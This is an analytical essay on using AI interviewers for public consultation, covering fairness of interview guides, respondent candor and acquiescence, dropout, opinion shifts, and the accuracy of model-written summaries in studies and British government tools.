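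The same method could test the effect of timing. The city would randomly invite some residents before a scheduled decision and others shortly after it. Because other news might change people's minds in between, the city would have to repeat this over several decisions. The critics would have a strong case if interviews that followed officials' guides regularly failed to bring out residents' top priorities, or if people stopped mentioning alternatives once the council had voted. If neither happened, their objection would apply only to subjects that a governor never asks about.

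A city that volunteered for this experiment would probably have less to hide than most. Good results there would show that officials can write a fair guide when they know someone will compare it with another. They would be much weaker evidence about a ministry that writes its guide alone and has a reason to avoid a subject. To study such a ministry, researchers would need access to guides it wrote outside any experiment, along with the complaints and petitions it received in the same months.

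## What people tell an AI interviewer, and whether it changes their views

Even a fair interview guide is of little use if people tell an AI interviewer no more than they would tell a pollster, or say things they don't believe. In several experiments since 2024, people have fairly consistently said more to an AI interviewer. It is harder to establish whether they are candid and whether being interviewed changes their opinions.

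### More reasons than a single "why"

A commissioner who wants to know people's reasons could add "Why?" to an ordinary poll. The experiment by Austin and colleagues is valuable mainly because it includes this cheaper alternative. In December 2024 they asked 2,243 Americans two closed questions, each with seven possible answers: whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the survey.

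| Version | What people answered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Poll only | The closed question | To measure opinions without any discussion |
| Poll, then "why" | The closed question, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" | To see what one fixed follow-up adds |
| Poll, then interview | The closed question, then an AI interview | To see what an interviewer adds, and whether people change an answer they have already given |
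| Interview, then poll | An open question and an AI interview, then the closed question | To see whether an interview affects people's first answer |
| Interview only | An open question and an AI interview | To see what people say when no poll question has come first |

Everyone answered both closed questions at the end of the survey, after questions about their personality and politics. All but the last group had already answered the two closed questions once.

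People wrote more than twice as much for the AI interviewer as for the fixed "why" question, about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. The researchers also counted distinct reasons, since extra words can be padding. Interviewed people gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

The comparison also shows that the share of people who mention a concern depends partly on how long they are questioned, which makes opinions harder to count. On average, 24% of interviewed people mentioned any given reason on the researchers' list, compared with 14% of those who got only the fixed question. The groups were in effect random halves of the same panel, so they presumably worried about the same things. The percentages in Anthropic's reports have the same problem.

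What people say also depends on the order of the questions. Tariff supporters who had answered the closed question first were more likely to mention domestic production, while those who began with the interview talked more about protecting jobs. About nine of the 41 reasons came up at clearly different rates in the two orders, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

The interviewer broke at least one instruction in about half the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once, and only a little over 60% of respondents then answered both. It still got people to expand on their answers in about 99% of interviews and broadened the discussion in about 70%.

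### What is in the extra text

Wuttke and colleagues gave the AI interviewer a harder test by comparing it with a full set of migration questions from an election survey. On one question, supporters of the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP placed themselves fairly close together, at 5.2 and 6.6 on an eleven-point scale from easing immigration to restricting it. But in the interviews, social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said and only 9% of what FDP supporters said. FDP supporters typically started with the labor market. Humanitarian concerns made up 1% of what supporters of the far-right AfD said, compared with 12% for supporters of the Left party.

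These contrasts are exploratory, as the researchers acknowledge, but they suggest that two groups can look alike in a poll and still want a government to fix different things. People in all the parties also spoke more often about government failure, cohesion and border control than about threats to their culture, a subject academics have studied a great deal.

Supporters of AI interviews may be less pleased with how people argued. The researchers divided the transcripts into about 16,000 short segments and classified the kind of argument in each. Roughly half were plain claims or judgments, about a tenth were personal stories, and less than 2% were statistics. A ten-minute interview gets people to say what they think and something about why, but it doesn't get most of them to reason carefully.

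In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues had an AI and human interviewers ask students about times when they had needed help with their studies. The AI got more text from the students, mostly because it was faster. It took about 3 seconds to produce a follow-up question, whereas the human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question. The AI therefore asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, averaging 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans. With only 41 students, a human advantage of up to 0.7 points remains possible.

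In two other comparisons, the AI also did about as well as people. In an earlier small test by Wuttke and colleagues, coders rated the answers given to AI and student interviewers as similar in quality. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, trained sociologists judged transcripts on several topics and considered the AI about as good as an average human expert interviewing through the same text chat. The text-only format matters because a good interviewer who can see a respondent's face has more information to work with.

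Guven and colleagues also had to discard all four AI interviews from their first day, because the AI repeated questions and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview. If a city interviewed 10,000 people in a day using an AI with the same fault, it would lose all 10,000 interviews, and many of those people might not come back.

A single follow-up question seems to achieve less than a full interview. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes an experiment in which researchers at NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, assigned 1,800 Americans to three versions of a survey about the country's biggest problem, the economy, news sources and jobs. In one version, the chatbot could ask people to elaborate once on each answer. This made answers to the two opinion questions more specific and better explained, but the words people added were no more distinctive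 than what everyone else wrote. However, the chatbot ran on a model that was already old when the survey took place in July 2024.

### Agreeing with the chatbot

Another version of the NORC survey tested a promising safeguard. After each answer, the chatbot told the respondent which category it had chosen, such as inflation for an answer about the economy, and asked whether this was right. If people correct mistakes on the spot, officials can be more confident that the coding reflects what people meant.

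But respondents were reluctant to correct the chatbot. When it proposed a category for their reasons for thinking the economy was doing well or badly, they confirmed the category 96% of the time. Three human coders, who read a sample of 100 answers to each question, agreed with only 67% of its proposals. When answers for which the chatbot found no category are included, the figures are 81% for respondents and 72% for coders.

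Respondents may be right in some of the cases where they and the coders disagree, because they know what they meant and the coders see only what they wrote. That doesn't easily explain why coders put between 10% and 40% of answers, depending on the question, under "none of the above", when fewer than 5% of respondents chose that option. The researchers call this acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a survey proposes.

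In the hypothetical town, a resident who complained about rent might therefore let the chatbot file her complaint under bus fares, since both concern the cost of living and she wants to finish. The council could then truthfully say that she had approved the category. The researchers suggest that showing people a list of categories might work better than asking for a yes or no. Acquiescence also makes it harder to interpret the high ratings people give when asked whether an interview captured their views.

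### Who stays for the interview

Of the 2,253 people Austin and colleagues recruited, ten dropped out, all before the interview began. But the recruits were regular, paid survey-takers. The other studies had more trouble with participation, even though nearly all of them also recruited people who had already agreed to take part in research. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, had an AI call members of an American survey panel. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) reports how many participants in a long-running study of cash payments accepted an AI conversation about their work.

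| Study | Starting group | Remaining | Where people were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | 2,253 recruits | 2,243 (over 99%) | Before the interview |
| *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* | 1,998 who began | 1,803 (90%) | During the survey, in all three versions |
| OpenResearch | 2,120 respondents | 1,396 (66%) | Chose not to have the AI conversation |
| Wuttke and colleagues | 1,039 assigned | 571 (55%) | Records that did not match; people who stopped, mainly in the voice group |
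| Leybzon and colleagues | 70 who picked up the phone | 30 (43%) | Mostly during the introduction |

The percentages don't measure quite the same thing. About a quarter of the people in the German study are missing from the results because of a clumsy procedure that better software would fix. Respondents had to copy an identification number into the interview window by hand, and the researchers could not later match every interview to its questionnaire.

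The dropout in voice interviews is more troubling. The German researchers assigned some people to speak, some to type and some to choose. Many of those who had to speak did not finish, and most of those who had a choice typed. In voice interviews, 56% of people reported no trouble giving their answers, compared with 79% of those who typed. Yet the people who did speak averaged about 609 words, twice as many as the others wrote. A voice option could help people who find writing difficult, but requiring everyone to speak would drive many away.

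Typing also seemed to tire people, as typed answers became steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange. Fatigue may explain why many respondents said they would prefer the ordinary questionnaire next time, even though most thought the interview captured their views much better and rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial. Those who had typed were especially likely to prefer the questionnaire. People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview. Reluctance to repeat the interview would matter to a government that wanted to consult the same residents every few months.

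In the telephone study, the AI introduced itself as an AI and offered people the chance to end the call. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction. There was no comparison group with human callers, so nobody knows how many would have hung up on a person. Eleven more left later, though the survey had up to 123 questions, and the length may have bothered them more than the voice. The share of people who finished once they had begun rose from 32% in a first round to 73% after the company that built the system had fixed its stutters and silences. Part of this improvement came from giving some people a shorter survey in the second round. (Several of the researchers work for that company.)

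About 79% of participants accepted OpenResearch's earlier invitation to an AI conversation about stress, compared with 66% for the later one about work. OpenResearch suggests several reasons for the decline, including that work is a duller subject, that some of those who declined knew from experience what the conversation would be like, and that public debate about AI had become more polarized. Only 9% of those who took part in the second conversation said they wouldn't want to use the format for other subjects, but that figure excludes everyone who turned the conversation down.

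Americans seem even less keen on using chatbots to communicate with their government. Only 10% see them as an effective way to communicate with Congress, according to an Ohio State University article on the survey behind Neblo's congressional testimony. The testimony gives 21%, which combines "somewhat" and "very" effective, so the lower figure may include only "very". In the same survey of 1,001 adults, 42% said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot on a representative's website. People may have been thinking of the chatbots that companies use to keep customers off the phone. An invitation that explains who will read the answers could get a better response, but it would have to overcome this first impression.

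Losing people matters most if those who leave have different needs or opinions from those who stay, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The NORC researchers found no demographic group that was especially likely to drop out because of the chatbot's questions. Austin and colleagues looked for groups that reacted differently to the interviewer in 588 comparisons and found 22 clear differences, fewer than would be expected by chance. One was that people who knew more about politics wrote about nine more words for the interviewer. This is the kind of advantage that worried Verba, but it is small and may be a coincidence. Neither study provides evidence about people who would never join an online panel.

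### Telling a machine

An AI interviewer should help most when people shade their answers to protect their image. A man who is embarrassed to tell a young interviewer that he can't pay his heating bill may find it easier to tell a machine, which won't think less of him.

There is some evidence that people are more candid when the interviewer isn't human. Leybzon and colleagues cite research from the 1990s and 2000s in which people gave less distorted answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer was involved. The 422 French voters whom Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed seemed comfortable discussing their politics, and some of those who preferred an AI interviewer said this was because it didn't judge them. But voters who felt comfortable may still have left things out, and the researchers had no way to check.

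The students Guven and colleagues studied may have felt freer to skip questions when an AI asked them. They could skip any question by pressing a button. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 interviewed by a person did. Refusing a machine may be less awkward. The students may also have treated the AI interview like a questionnaire, or grown tired of follow-ups that seemed repetitive. The researchers treat the skips as a weakness of the AI interview. But a resident questioned by her own government benefits from being able to refuse without embarrassment, even if the city gets less data.

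OpenResearch has more direct evidence that people confide in chatbots. One participant described training for two jobs "under the table" and never getting paid. Another said they would have lost health insurance by taking a full-time job. Several people first reported one job and mentioned other income only when the AI asked further. Some had not thought of it as work, so this shows the value of follow-up questions as much as candor. Still, many people would hesitate to tell an official these things.

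The participants were talking to a research organization that had studied them for years and that kept their names and study numbers from the AI model. If the tax office ran the same chatbot, the person with undeclared income would have good reason not to mention it. With an AI interviewer, people don't have to face a human interviewer's reaction, but whoever commissioned the interviews can still read the answers. People may even fear punishment more, because the software stores every word, while a human interviewer might choose to leave a remark about undeclared work out of the notes.

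People may also exaggerate to an AI. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers by Akshat Lakhiwal, a researcher at its business school. Applicants exaggerated considerably more when they knew an AI would evaluate their video interviews than when they expected a person to. They admitted this, and an analysis of the videos confirmed it. Many didn't know what the AI was looking for, so they tried everything.

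A job interview is an extreme case because the applicant wants something and the AI helps decide who gets it. An interview about migration policy offers no such reward, but some government interviews would fall in between. If residents believe that the city will repair the streets that people complain about most, they have a reason to exaggerate the damage on their own street. If they believe that software will pick out the most urgent cases, they may try to guess which words it responds to, as the job seekers did.

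None of these experiments tested an interviewer run by a government, so they don't show how candid residents would be with one. To find out, a city and a university could interview residents with the same AI and the same questions, including some about things people might hide, such as unpaid fees or informal work. They would tell half the residents, chosen at random, that only the university would see their transcripts, and the other half that the city would see them too. Both statements would have to be true. If the second group admitted to much less, the difference would show roughly how much more people hide when they know the city will see their answers, but not how much both groups hid from the university.

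### Changed minds

Austin and colleagues found that the interviews also affected people's poll answers. When the interview came first, answers on immigration were 0.35 points more favorable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, on the seven-point scale. The 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.57, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. Answers on tariffs did not shift.

When the interview came after the closed question, the researchers could compare each person's first answer with their answer at the end of the survey. The table shows how much more these people changed their answers than people who took only the poll. An answer counts as more extreme if it is further from the middle of the scale.

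| | Fixed "why" | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on immigration | 6 percentage points more | 13 percentage points more |
| Changed their answer on tariffs | 3 points more (uncertain) | 8 points more |
| Became more extreme on immigration | 0.057 scale points (uncertain) | 0.064 scale points |
| Became more extreme on tariffs | 0.024 scale points (uncertain) | 0.045 scale points |

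Results are called "uncertain" if their 95% interval includes zero. The shift toward the extremes was tiny even after an AI interview. On immigration, it was equivalent to about six people in a hundred each moving one step outward and the rest not moving. If all the additional answer changes were single steps, about ten people in a hundred moved outward and three moved inward.

The fixed "why" had almost the same effect on how extreme the immigration answers were, so asking people to justify themselves may be enough, and the AI may have contributed little. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* cites earlier research in which open follow-up questions in ordinary web surveys led a few people to change previous answers. The AI interviewer does seem to have unsettled more people than the fixed question did, but this could be because it asked for reasons several times.

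One reading is that people thought harder. Austin and colleagues use the political theorist Robert Goodin's phrase "deliberation within" for reflection inside a person's own head. They also refer to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that most people have a number of considerations, some of them conflicting, rather than a finished opinion, and answer a poll based on whatever comes to mind first.

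On this account, people can become more one-sided without any bias. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about undocumented immigrants, seven in favor of letting them stay and three against. If she answers a pollster based on the first one that occurs to her, she will support letting them stay 70% of the time. If an interviewer draws out five of the ten at random and she goes with the majority, she will support it about 92% of the time. Among a hundred people like her, support would rise from about 70 to 92, although nobody had learned anything or been pressured. The second figure would also be a better guide to what these people think on balance.

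The interviewer may instead have helped form the opinion it recorded. People often look for arguments that support what they have already said. Someone who has just ticked "somewhat agree" and then has to defend it three times may talk herself into "agree". Neblo's warning about this tendency is based on the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.

The simplest version of this suspicion, that the AI argued people into a position, doesn't fit the data well. Another language model checked the transcripts and found that the interviewer had corrected people in about 6% of interviews and pushed back against their views in about 5%. The researchers think even these figures are too high. But even if these were all different interviews, and the AI always pushed toward letting immigrants stay, each of these people would have had to move by more than three points on a seven-point scale to produce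 an average shift of 0.35. A few neutral-sounding questions asked of everyone could have had a subtler influence, though. The interviewer's instructions were to find out whether people were open to arguments that might change their thinking, and asking about that already invites them to reconsider.

The poll question also differed. Before answering, people who had already been interviewed read a sentence saying that they had now "discussed this and thought it through". This sentence may have encouraged them to give the answer they thought a reflective person would give. The experiment can't separate its effect from that of the interview.

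The tariff results do not fit well with the first reading, that interviews simply bring out more of what people already had in mind. People in this sample leaned against tariffs almost as clearly as they leaned toward letting immigrants stay, so on that reading opposition to tariffs should also have grown, but it did not. Perhaps people had fewer thoughts about tariffs to bring out, or perhaps they feel ashamed more easily of a harsh answer about immigrants than of a mistaken one about tariffs.

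Counting how many people cross the middle of the scale could help explain the small shift toward the extremes. If people merely defend their first answer, hardly any should cross. If they are weighing more considerations than before, some of those whose first answer was unusual for them should end up on the other side. Austin and colleagues report only the average distance from the middle, which can't distinguish the two explanations, but they could count the crossings in the data they already have.

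A better test would be whether people's answers hold up over time, but the experiment didn't measure this, because people answered the last questions minutes after the interview. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an encouraging result from another subject. The economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland had an AI interview people about why they did or didn't own stocks. What people said predicted the choices they made in a follow-up survey eight months later, so the interviews had recorded more than passing thoughts. But the result may not carry over to tariffs, because few people have had to make decisions about them, while most have had to make some decision about their savings.

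Both readings are probably partly true, and a commissioner has to act before researchers settle the question. A city that finds 60% support for a new tram line after interviewing people about it shouldn't conclude that support has grown from the 50% in last year's poll, because the interview itself may have shifted opinion. The German study has the same problem, since everyone answered the questionnaire after the interview. The city could ask the poll question before the interview for a random half of its respondents and after it for the rest. It could then measure how far the interview had shifted opinion about the tram, but it still wouldn't know which answer to trust.

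## What is kept and lost when AI summarizes the answers

A respondent can explain her views clearly to an AI interviewer and still have no effect, because most officials will read only a summary of what thousands of people said. The summary may leave out her point or misstate how common it was.

### From transcripts to findings

A commissioner can give a language model the transcripts and ask for the main points. In this kind of free summary, the model decides which remarks make the same point, which points to include, and whether to write "many people" or "some people". It makes all these choices at once, and a reader can't check them without going back to the transcripts.

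The alternative is to code the transcripts and count the results, but the coding still requires judgment. Whoever writes the list of categories decides, for example, whether "my rent is too high" and "I can't find an apartment" are one complaint or two. If the list separates them, each may rank below parking even though more people complained about housing overall.

Someone also has to decide which parts of an interview to count. When Claude sorted the answers to Anthropic's question about worries, 27% of respondents were worried that AI is unreliable. When it looked for people who had discussed unreliability anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37%. Both figures may be correct, but the choice between them changes how common the concern appears.

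Some software combines the two methods. According to Google's guide to the program that organized Bowling Green's ideas, its Gemini model first sorts statements into topics and subtopics, then summarizes each subtopic, and finally writes an overview based on those summaries. An idea can drop out at either summarizing stage. However, the program measures agreement by participants' votes, not the model's impression. Separate interviews produce no votes, so somebody has to count what people said.

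### Good reasons with the wrong weights

Austin and colleagues tried both methods on the same interviews. They first asked a model for the major reasons people gave, with a label for how common each one was. They repeated this many times because a model's answers vary between runs. A typical run produced seven reasons, but the number ranged from one to 16. To count how often each reason came up, they had the model label people's comments using a fixed list of reasons from these summaries.

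The table compares one randomly chosen summary with the counts. It covers people who supported legal status for undocumented immigrants and had answered the poll question before their interview.

| Reason | Label in the free summary | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Contribution to the economy | High | 43.7% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
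| Long residence in the country | Medium | 14.1% |
| Simpler, faster legal process | Low | 13.8% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |
| Security vetting | Low | No separate count |

The model described the reasons well, but its "high", "medium" and "low" labels are a poor guide to how common each reason was. It gave the most common reason only a "medium", the same label it gave a reason that fewer than 7% of people mentioned. It labeled family concerns "high" and a faster legal process "low", although almost equal numbers of people mentioned them.

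Overlapping categories may explain some of this. The summary's moral category included empathy for people fleeing dire conditions, which could also count as a humanitarian concern. If all the moral remarks were grouped with the family ones, the combined category would cover up to 43.8% of supporters, and a rating of "high" would be fair. The model may also have underrated the clean record because it listed security vetting separately, though it wrote that only a few people had mentioned vetting.

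The counts aren't perfect either, because a model did the labeling. People checked 300 of the labels and found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful. This check couldn't catch reasons that the model left unlabeled, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

A scholar who wants to know how people think about immigration could still use the free summary, because the range of reasons is interesting. If the frequencies matter later, the scholar or a critic can go back and count. But a government drafting a law has to decide what to put first. With these labels, it might build the law around keeping families together and treat criminal checks as a detail, although almost half of the supporters had mentioned a clean record. It could then lose many of the supporters it was relying on, and the law might already be in force by the time anyone recounted.

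Frequency shouldn't decide everything. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which tests a tool for British government consultations, recommends writing "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", because respondents are self-selected and a common theme isn't necessarily the most important one for a decision. This is sensible, but officials who use broad wording still need to know which view was dominant.

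### Coverage and prevalence error

It helps to measure omissions and wrong weights separately. Coverage measures omissions as *C* = *m* / *N*, where *N* is the number of respondents and *m* is the number whose main point appears in the summary.

Prevalence error, *E* = |*s* − *p*|, is the gap between a point's frequency as stated in a summary, *s*, and its counted frequency, *p*. Averaging *E* over all the points in a summary scores the whole summary. Labels have to be converted to numbers before *E* can be calculated. If officials take "high" to mean at least 40%, for example, the error for family concerns in the table above is at least 26.5 percentage points.

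Suppose a council interviews 1,000 residents about its library. Of these, 600 mainly want longer opening hours, 300 a quiet room, and 100 an entrance without steps. The council receives two summaries.

| | Counted share | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer hours | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Quiet room | 30% | 30% | Not mentioned |
| Entrance without steps | 10% | 50% | Not mentioned |
| **Coverage** | | 100% | 60% |
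| **Average prevalence error** | | 27 points | 0 points |

Summary A includes everyone's main point, but the council could conclude from it that few people care about opening hours. Every number in Summary B is correct, but the council would not learn from it that some residents can't get into the building.

A summary with high coverage can still have a serious omission. In the hypothetical town with the bus interviews, a summary could leave out all 600 people who mentioned rent and still have 94% coverage. Commissioners should also calculate coverage separately for groups that a summary is likely to miss. Neither measure can detect worries that respondents never mentioned.

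### Unusual opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether language models neglect minority views. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each of ten questions and had models summarize them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion, and then used that model to grade 18 language models.

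For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented the people who said yes less well than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale and is about as large as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst models.

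People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002.

Most of the people who felt they were in a minority didn't have unusual opinions. One person who wasn't sure about tariffs and wanted more data felt unusual, although many others had written something similar. Another wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, which few others thought, but didn't feel unusual. The researchers suggest that people who feel alone with a view express it less clearly or confidently, which makes it easier to overlook. If so, summaries would further disadvantage people who find it hard to make their case.

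These results depend on a model's grades, which correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model). The grading model may miss an unusual opinion that a summary does contain, and the comparison with random groups can't rule this out. The models it graded date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A short summary should give less space to rare views. AI policymakers don't need to know that one respondent uses AI to help ferment kombucha. But if one person in a hundred points out that blind people's software can't read a new benefits form, officials need to hear about it.

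More interviews won't necessarily improve a free summary. In the same study, quality rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then leveled off. It is less clear whether an opinion's position in the input matters. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of bias in debate summaries, cites evidence that language models make less use of material in the middle of a long text. The order of opinions made no meaningful difference in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, but those opinions were much shorter than interviews.

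### What the British tests measured

The British government has tested its software on real consultations. Its best-known program, Consult, codes and counts. It proposes a list of themes after processing all the responses, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports how this worked for the Department for Work and Pensions, which was consulting people about changes to health and disability benefits. (The Incubator is the government team that built Consult.)

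The officials who approve the themes can add, change or remove them. This guards against the software's mistakes, but it also means a department decides which categories of criticism of its own plans to count. In the bus example, an official could have added a category for rent, or deleted one the software had proposed.

In the test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Reviewers working alone left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of responses. When two reviewers checked the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

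The comparison is too generous to Consult, because all the reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. Two people who separately edit the same draft will usually end up further from each other than from the draft. If each changed a random 27% of responses, only 53% would be the same as the draft in both versions. People may also accept a theme they wouldn't have thought of themselves, especially when they are working quickly, and the median time per response was 19 seconds.

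The Department for Transport tested its own tool with and without this influence. In the blind test, people analyzed the responses without seeing the tool's results. In the other, they corrected the tool's results. The evaluation uses a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct themes that the tool assigned (*R*) with the share of its assigned themes that were correct (*P*). The formula is *F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If a reviewer chooses two themes for a response and the tool assigns one of them and no others, then *R* is 0.5, *P* is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

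| | Blind test | People corrected the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool had found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different questions, so the difference may not be entirely due to reviewers seeing the tool's results. Still, Consult's F1 of 0.816 comes from reviewers who were correcting its work, and a blind test would probably have produced a lower score.

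The benefits test is also least informative about rare themes. The Incubator found that reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking, but it left out themes that came up in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. Where reviewers had checked 5,000 responses, this could exclude a theme raised by nearly 250 people. Reviewers also decided that 4.5% of responses fitted none of the listed themes. They added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult seems to miss points more often than it wrongly adds them.

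Consult did about equally well with disabled and non-disabled respondents, with reviewers changing 27.0% of its choices for the first group and 27.6% for the second. This matters because the consultation was about disability benefits. The Incubator did not test for differences by income, education or native language. The Department for Transport compared several demographic groups and found no systematic differences in its tool's accuracy.

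Manual analysis can also miss rare views. Analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the transport department's guidance is to read 100 to 200 responses. A theme that 1% of people raise has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100, and a 13% chance with 200. Software can process every response, and the department's tool has a separate step that looks for rare themes, called "golden insights". For minority views, this may work better than a tired team of analysts.

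How many responses officials will still read is uncertain. In 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response, though they would still check the themes and how the software had sorted the responses. But according to the Incubator's page *Insights*, when another department used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read all of them to write the full report.

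All these tests used written answers, often of only a few dozen words. Typed interviews in the German migration study averaged about 300 words, and people may change their minds partway through one. A tool that codes short answers well could do worse with interviews.

### Letting others check

Team Mirai gives outsiders the most material for checking its summary, because it publishes every session and cites individual interviews. A reader can quickly discover that a finding has no basis, but would have to read many sessions to notice that a finding is missing. The citations also can't prove that a finding was common, because a few dozen quotations could support almost any ranking. Anno acknowledged to Schneier and Sanders that his AI tools may give an incomplete or slanted picture of what people said.

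Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort the interviews, some of which contained complaints about Claude. The published categories include unflattering ones, such as AI that agrees with people too readily, so there is no obvious sign of slant. People reviewed the published quotations by hand to remove identifying details, but this did not test whether Claude had sorted the interviews correctly. Anthropic could have another company's model sort a random sample and publish how often the two models agreed.

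Wuttke and colleagues involved people more closely in the coding by having trained researchers check the model's labels against a written codebook. They report high agreement and have released their data. Because the researchers could see the model's labels, they may have been too ready to accept them, like Consult's reviewers. Having people code a few hundred passages without seeing those labels would show how much this mattered.

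At the end of the interview, the software could also show each respondent a short summary of what she said and let her rewrite it. In the NORC experiment, people confirmed almost any category the chatbot proposed, so it would be better to ask "What is missing or wrong?" than "Is this right?" Respondents could also mark their most important point so that analysts wouldn't have to guess it.

A report can mislead even if each individual summary is correct. To catch this, the commissioner would have to send the finished report to the people interviewed and ask whether it includes their main point. The share who said yes would be a direct estimate of coverage. However, the commissioner would need to keep contact details, and the people who replied might be unusually satisfied or angry.

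Outsiders are better placed to check the weights. A university or a tenants' association could recode a random sample of 400 transcripts, starting with its own categories to avoid repeating the commissioner's omissions. That would be enough to estimate how common a theme is to within about five percentage points, and a theme raised by 1% of respondents would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once. At three minutes per transcript, one person could read them all in 20 hours. The commissioner shouldn't choose the sample, and two people should code each transcript independently, since careful readers also disagree.

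Publishing every transcript would let anyone do this, but it would reduce respondents' privacy. Removing names doesn't make an interview anonymous if the respondent mentions her illness, her employer and the street where she lives. The risk is small when strangers discuss the size of the Diet and much larger when people in a small town explain why they need disability benefits. Respondents who know that their neighbors could read the transcript may also say less.

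Members of the public who discussed Consult in sessions run by the British foundation Nesta wanted more human checking on sensitive and local issues. Publishing transcripts could also do the most harm on these issues. A city could instead let outside researchers read the transcripts under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the categories, the counts, and quotations that respondents had approved.

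## The view that interviews count only if the government must respond

Some people who build or study public consultations think interviews give a government useful advice but count as citizen voice only if it has to respond. Otherwise, a council could write a fair interview guide, let outsiders check the summary and then ignore what residents said. A government that has to respond could still refuse what people ask for, but it would have to say publicly what it will do about their points and why.

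### Why advice may not be enough

Anno holds the mildest version of this view. He thinks people will tire of contributing unless they see political action follow, but he treats AI interviews as a source of perspectives rather than a vote. He decides which proposals enter his party's manifesto, and Schneier and Sanders stress that he therefore remains fully accountable for it.

Beth Noveck, the chief AI strategist of the state of New Jersey, objected to "conversation without consequences" in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, her testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025. She was describing officials who invite people to talk but create no path from the talk to a decision. Some of her examples involve a lack of capacity, which AI could have helped with. She once helped an incoming presidential administration collect 44,000 ideas from the public, and her team had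 no way to find the good ones. Other examples involve a process that needed different rules. Residents of Madrid submitted more than 28,000 proposals in the first seven years of the city's online platform, and the city enacted one. Each proposal needed the support of 1% of the population and took over a year to reach final consideration.

Noveck proposes that a committee considering a draft bill publish a short "What We Heard" summary explaining which suggestions it adopted, which it rejected and why. She also wants officials to ask narrower questions. In her earlier project, patent examiners asked the public for evidence that an invention wasn't new, rather than whether they liked the patent. Specific questions bring in information officials can use, and specific points are easier to reply to than a general mood.

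But narrow questions also give the commissioner more control over the agenda. A resident asked which clause of a transport bill is unclear has even less room to talk about rent than one asked what she thinks of the buses. Noveck's solution is to also consult people before anyone has drafted a bill. In St. Louis, more than 16,000 residents took part in deciding how to spend a $250 million legal settlement. They named and ranked the most pressing problems, city departments worked out proposals, and residents reviewed these before the final bill passed.

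Boston has taken a step toward AI interviews by deploying an AI tool, built by Noveck's students, that lets residents comment on the city's permit process and asks them clarifying questions. Staff can then sort the comments and send them to the right office. The tool is closer to a complaint line than to a mass interview because residents start the conversation. Noveck describes in detail what staff can do with the comments, but doesn't say whether residents hear back.

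Eric Gordon has spent nearly two decades designing games, art and theater to bring people to local consultations. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) reports that governments are rarely inclined to do anything with the views they collect. Officials benefit politically from holding a meeting but gain little from analyzing the results, and they fear that if they listen, people will expect more than they can deliver. This contradicts the argument that officials fail to listen because they lack the means. If Gordon is right, governments will mostly leave better summaries unused too.

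Gordon thinks of listening as a relationship in which the speaker trusts the listener to take in and remember what she says. His best example is Evanston, Illinois, which received data in 2022 showing that life expectancy in its mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city average. Before releasing the data, the city invited people from the neighborhood to examine it, add local knowledge and discuss what it meant. Gordon says residents were then generally willing to work with the city instead of suspecting its motives. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one successful case how residents would have reacted to an ordinary press release.

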